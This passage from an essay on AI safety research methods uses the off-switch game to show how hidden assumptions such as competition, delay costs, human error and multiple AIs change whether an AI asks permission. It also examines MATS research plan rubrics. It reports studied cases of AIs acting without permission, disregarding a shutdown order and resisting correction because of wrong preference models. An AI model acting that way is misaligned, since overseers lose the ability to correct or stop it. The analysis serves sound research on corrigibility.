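| AI progress is fast | It takes ten years | 6 | 2 | Unchanged |
| A bad investment is permanent | The family can undo it at a cost of 1 | 6 | 5.6 | True, but matters much less |
| The family judges correctly | It makes the wrong call 10% of the time | 5 | 2 | True, with a smaller margin |
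| The family judges correctly | It tosses a coin | 1 | 2 | False |
| The AI is unsure of the value | It is certain the value is +10 | 10 | 10 | A tie |
| Waiting is free | Each delay costs 5 | 1 | 2 | False |

The last row adds competition. A rival company's AI is looking for the same investments, so every delay costs the family c on average. The rival is an invented addition to the game. Similar delay costs appear in published work, but in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* the cost comes from the urgency of the task, not from a competitor. Asking is now worth 6 − c and acting at once is still worth 2, so the AI asks only while c is below 4.

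If the family also makes the wrong call with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e − c, where c is the loss from delay, and the AI asks only when 10e + c is below 4. If the family is wrong one time in five, the AI therefore asks only when c is below 2.

An AI that stops asking when c reaches 5 is working properly, because stopping is best for the family on average, and the family might well agree. In the original game, the robot loses nothing by waiting. That assumption is reasonable for a project years ahead of its rivals, or for any decision that isn't urgent. So a project's lead does matter in the off-switch game, though the problem doesn't mention it.

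Competition also affects how developers design the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot less sure of people's wishes than its evidence warrants will ask more often but produce less value, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. That extra caution would put a company with close rivals at a disadvantage.

In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave removed three of the game's assumptions: that it lasts one round, that the person is rational and that feedback is free. In their 100-round example, the person rejects the AI's first proposal and tells it to shut down. The AI learns that this proposal was bad, but it has 99 rounds left and another idea, so its best move is to stay on and propose that. Freedman and Gleave fixed this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which means "don't do that, but stay on". An AI that can expect "wait"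 whenever its other ideas are worth hearing has no reason to ignore an order to shut down.

Freedman and Gleave's fixes rely more on other assumptions. People make more mistakes when they judge long plans, so the AI should ask about small steps. That means many questions, and an AI that is penalized for each one will skip some. They compare an AI that asks every question to a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug. They also noticed that the AIs in their examples usually failed mildly, by pausing or waiting, and were unlikely to carry out a plan the person had just rejected.

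Other researchers have changed the assumptions about what the AI and the person know. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* showed that an AI with a wrong model of human preferences may not accept correction. Gleave gives the example of an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream, so when you ask for chocolate, it assumes you are mistaken about your own tastes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example where the AI knows which versions of an operating system some code will run on, but only the person knows which version they have. The paper proves that in games like this, an AI's best plan can include acting without permission, even when the person is perfectly rational.

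### Backward reasoning: the story in which the solution helps

In the remaining test, the researcher writes a story in which solving the problem prevents a catastrophe, then marks every step that requires a fast takeoff, a lead over rivals or a single AI. Here is such a story for the off-switch game.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A company builds an AI that could do enormous harm | None of the three |
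| Its developers make it accurately unsure of what people want | None of the three, but control over the AI's design |
| The AI thinks of a plan that looks good and would be a disaster | None of the three |
| It asks before it acts | A lead, or a decision that can wait |
| The person understands the plan and blocks it | The opposite of speed, since people must still be able to judge the AI's plans |
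| No other AI carries out a similar plan | Unity and a lead, or the same safeguard in every powerful AI |

The story needs a lead in two places, but a fast takeoff would make the story less plausible. An AI that went far beyond human ability in a month would soon propose plans that nobody could evaluate. In the savings example, this raises e, so the AI either stops asking or gets worthless answers. Someone who took up the off-switch game because they feared a sudden takeoff would be working on a problem that fits a slower one better.

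A researcher may be unable to write any such story. For example, nobody can yet say how solving logical uncertainty would help. In that case, the researcher has reason to drop the catastrophe from the introduction, but the problem may still be worth studying.

### What to do with an assumption once it is visible

The cheapest response is to keep the assumption and state it. A simplification does no harm if readers can see it, and a student with three months may have no time for anything else. A paper on the off-switch game could include a paragraph like this:

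> In the model, one AI serves one person and makes one decision. We assume that the person judges the action correctly and that waiting for an answer doesn't reduce the payoff. The theorem doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. Competition between developers would matter, because it could make delays harmful, and in our example the AI stops asking once a delay reduces the payoff by more than 4. We also assume that developers can give an AI accurate uncertainty about what its user wants, which we don't know how to do for a language model. We expect several companies to build powerful AI, so our assumption about waiting is a simplification.

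The paragraph gives where the result fails and separates what the model contains from what the researchers expect. A reader who disagrees with the forecast can still use the theorem.

A more ambitious response is to prove the result for a wider case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed human error only for an AI whose beliefs follow a bell curve and a person whose mistakes follow one particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, covers any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and shows that the AI's choice depends on five statistics.

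Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, added a second AI. If the values of the two AIs' actions simply add up, and each AI would ask when the other is switched off, then both will ask when both are running. The same argument works for any number of AIs, but small departures from simple addition can break the result. In one version of their model, an AI asks if it expects to gain no more than 0.5 from acting, so an AI that expects 0.4 will ask. If the other AI is going to act anyway, and running both actions together brings a bonus of 0.15, the first AI expects 0.55 and doesn't ask.

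The last option is to change the problem. This makes sense when the solution helps only under an assumption the researcher doesn't believe, and the result is false without it. For someone who expects close competition, the answer to "Will the AI ask?" is already no whenever c is above 4. They could ask instead how rival companies might bring c down. If every company's AI had to get approval before making this kind of investment, no rival could exploit a delay. The mathematics would be mostly the same, but the research would be about enforcement and agreements.

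### The same tests on newer defaults

Problems with several AIs also have default assumptions. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate their result with a firm that may run two advertising campaigns, each controlled by its own AI. Both AIs answer to one marketing manager, who knows the true profits but sometimes makes the wrong choice. Each AI is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other. If both campaigns run, they split one budget.

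If the other AI is switched off, each one prefers to ask, by 0.49 to 0.48. With both running, the manager might run only the other campaign if the first AI asks, so the first AI does slightly better by launching at once (0.41 against 0.39). The second AI's best reply is to launch too, and neither can then gain by changing its own choice. Their expected payoffs are −0.10 and 0.10, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both had asked.

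Asking "Who owns them?" shows that this is not a multipolar problem. One firm owns both AIs, and the real profit is the same for both, so the example would fit equally well inside a single project years ahead of everyone else. Agrawal and colleagues leave the case of several overseers to later work and expect it to be harder.

Their AIs also move at the same time, can't communicate and don't update their beliefs. Communication could help them agree to ask, or help one mislead the other. Removing the manager's mistakes has the largest effect. If the manager always chose the best option, asking would be at least as good as acting for each AI, whatever the other did, and the failure would disappear.

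For problems about rivals, it helps to make the reverse substitution, replacing "several agents of similar strength" with "one agent years ahead of the rest." The advertising example still works after this change, but a theorem about bargaining loses most of its point.

Asking how the AI in a problem was built can reveal an assumption that it is a language model. Suppose a student wants to detect harmful plans in the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. The problem disappears if the AI is instead a brain-like system that learns as it works and writes nothing down. For a solution to prevent a catastrophe, the first dangerous AIs must also reason in text that people can read and that reflects what the AIs are doing. The project is a good one if the student believes they will, but a student who hasn't thought about it is relying on that assumption without noticing.

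*When Should AI Agents Ask?* makes a less obvious default assumption, that the AI is cooperative. It describes a kind of system that companies already sell, which can look something up or ask a person. The controller in its model minimises the sum of four costs, none of which represents an AI with a reason to avoid the answer. The model can therefore help developers make a cooperative assistant less annoying, but a researcher who wanted to use it for safety would have to argue separately that the assistant is cooperative.

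### What training programmes ask for

MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each round, makes its fellows write down a threat model. Its *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for that summer's fellows, required two to five pages covering a plausible threat model or risk factor, a theory of change (how the project might reduce that risk), the main ways the project could fail, and the reasons for choosing it. MATS expected this to take five to eight hours and modelled the plan on an application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds AI safety work. Fellows chose their projects in consultation with their mentors, whose assessment remained the main criterion for continuing in the programme.

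Graders gave up to 20 points out of 100 for the threat model, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned work. For the threat model, they checked whether the fellow explained how much the project could affect the risk, how feasible that was and how neglected. For the theory of change, they checked whether the plan stated its key assumptions. None of the criteria covers the number of AIs, who owns them or the speed of progress, so a fellow could copy a scenario from the reading list and still score well. The instructions do more than most to make newcomers choose a threat model, but they don't require them to check that their problem matches it.

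There is little evidence about whether the exercise helps. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, fellows in an earlier round rated their improvement in constructing theories of change at 1.25 points out of 10, compared with 1.93 for breadth of knowledge and 1.53 for technical depth. These ratings are self-reported, and there was no comparison group.

MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) compared research plan scores from three later rounds with mentors' evaluations of the same people. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. Correlations between the scores and later publications were between −0.04 and 0.08. MATS concluded that the plans were worth keeping as a "forcing function" for fellows but were a poor substitute for mentors' judgement.

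These figures don't show that writing a threat model is useless. All the fellows wrote plans, so MATS had no comparison group. The scores cover the whole plan, and the rubrics changed between rounds. A good threat model might also improve a fellow's choice of problem without improving mentor ratings or publication counts. A better test would ask a random half of the fellows in a round to answer the six questions in the first week. Reviewers who didn't know which fellows had answered them could then judge how accurately the final papers state their assumptions, and count how many fellows changed their problem.

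### Whether early scrutiny kills good theory

Some theorists would object to asking these questions at the start. New ideas are vague, and a student who has to justify one in its first week may drop it for a duller project that is easier to justify. When Löb proved his theorem, nobody could have described how it might help two AI programs cooperate. A strict supervisor might also have rejected the off-switch game because it has only one robot, one person and one decision.

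Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed complications they had left out of the off-switch game, including a penalty for disabling the switch, more options, a person unsure of the robot's plans, and a second person. Other researchers then took up several of these gaps. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* limits what the person knows, Freedman and Gleave added more rounds and a penalty for asking questions, and Agrawal and colleagues studied a second AI, partly within MATS. The case with a second person is still largely open. Here a list of assumptions became a list of projects for newcomers. This is only one case, though, and ideas that people abandoned after early criticism leave no papers to count.

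Doing these steps at different times removes some of the conflict. A researcher can answer the six questions before having a result, and "I don't know yet" is an acceptable answer to any of them. Removal and backward reasoning can wait until there is a theorem, or at least a conjecture, to test. MATS tells its fellows that the plan "should not get in the way of conducting research" and lets them depart from it later.

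The objection is stronger when the answers affect someone's career. MATS warned fellows that their mentors would probably take the plan into account, and that it would be the basis for their grant proposals. A student in that position has a reason to write a confident story, even though the rubric rewards admitting uncertainty. A supervisor who wants to know what a student's problem assumes will probably learn more by discussing the six questions with them before anyone grades the answers.
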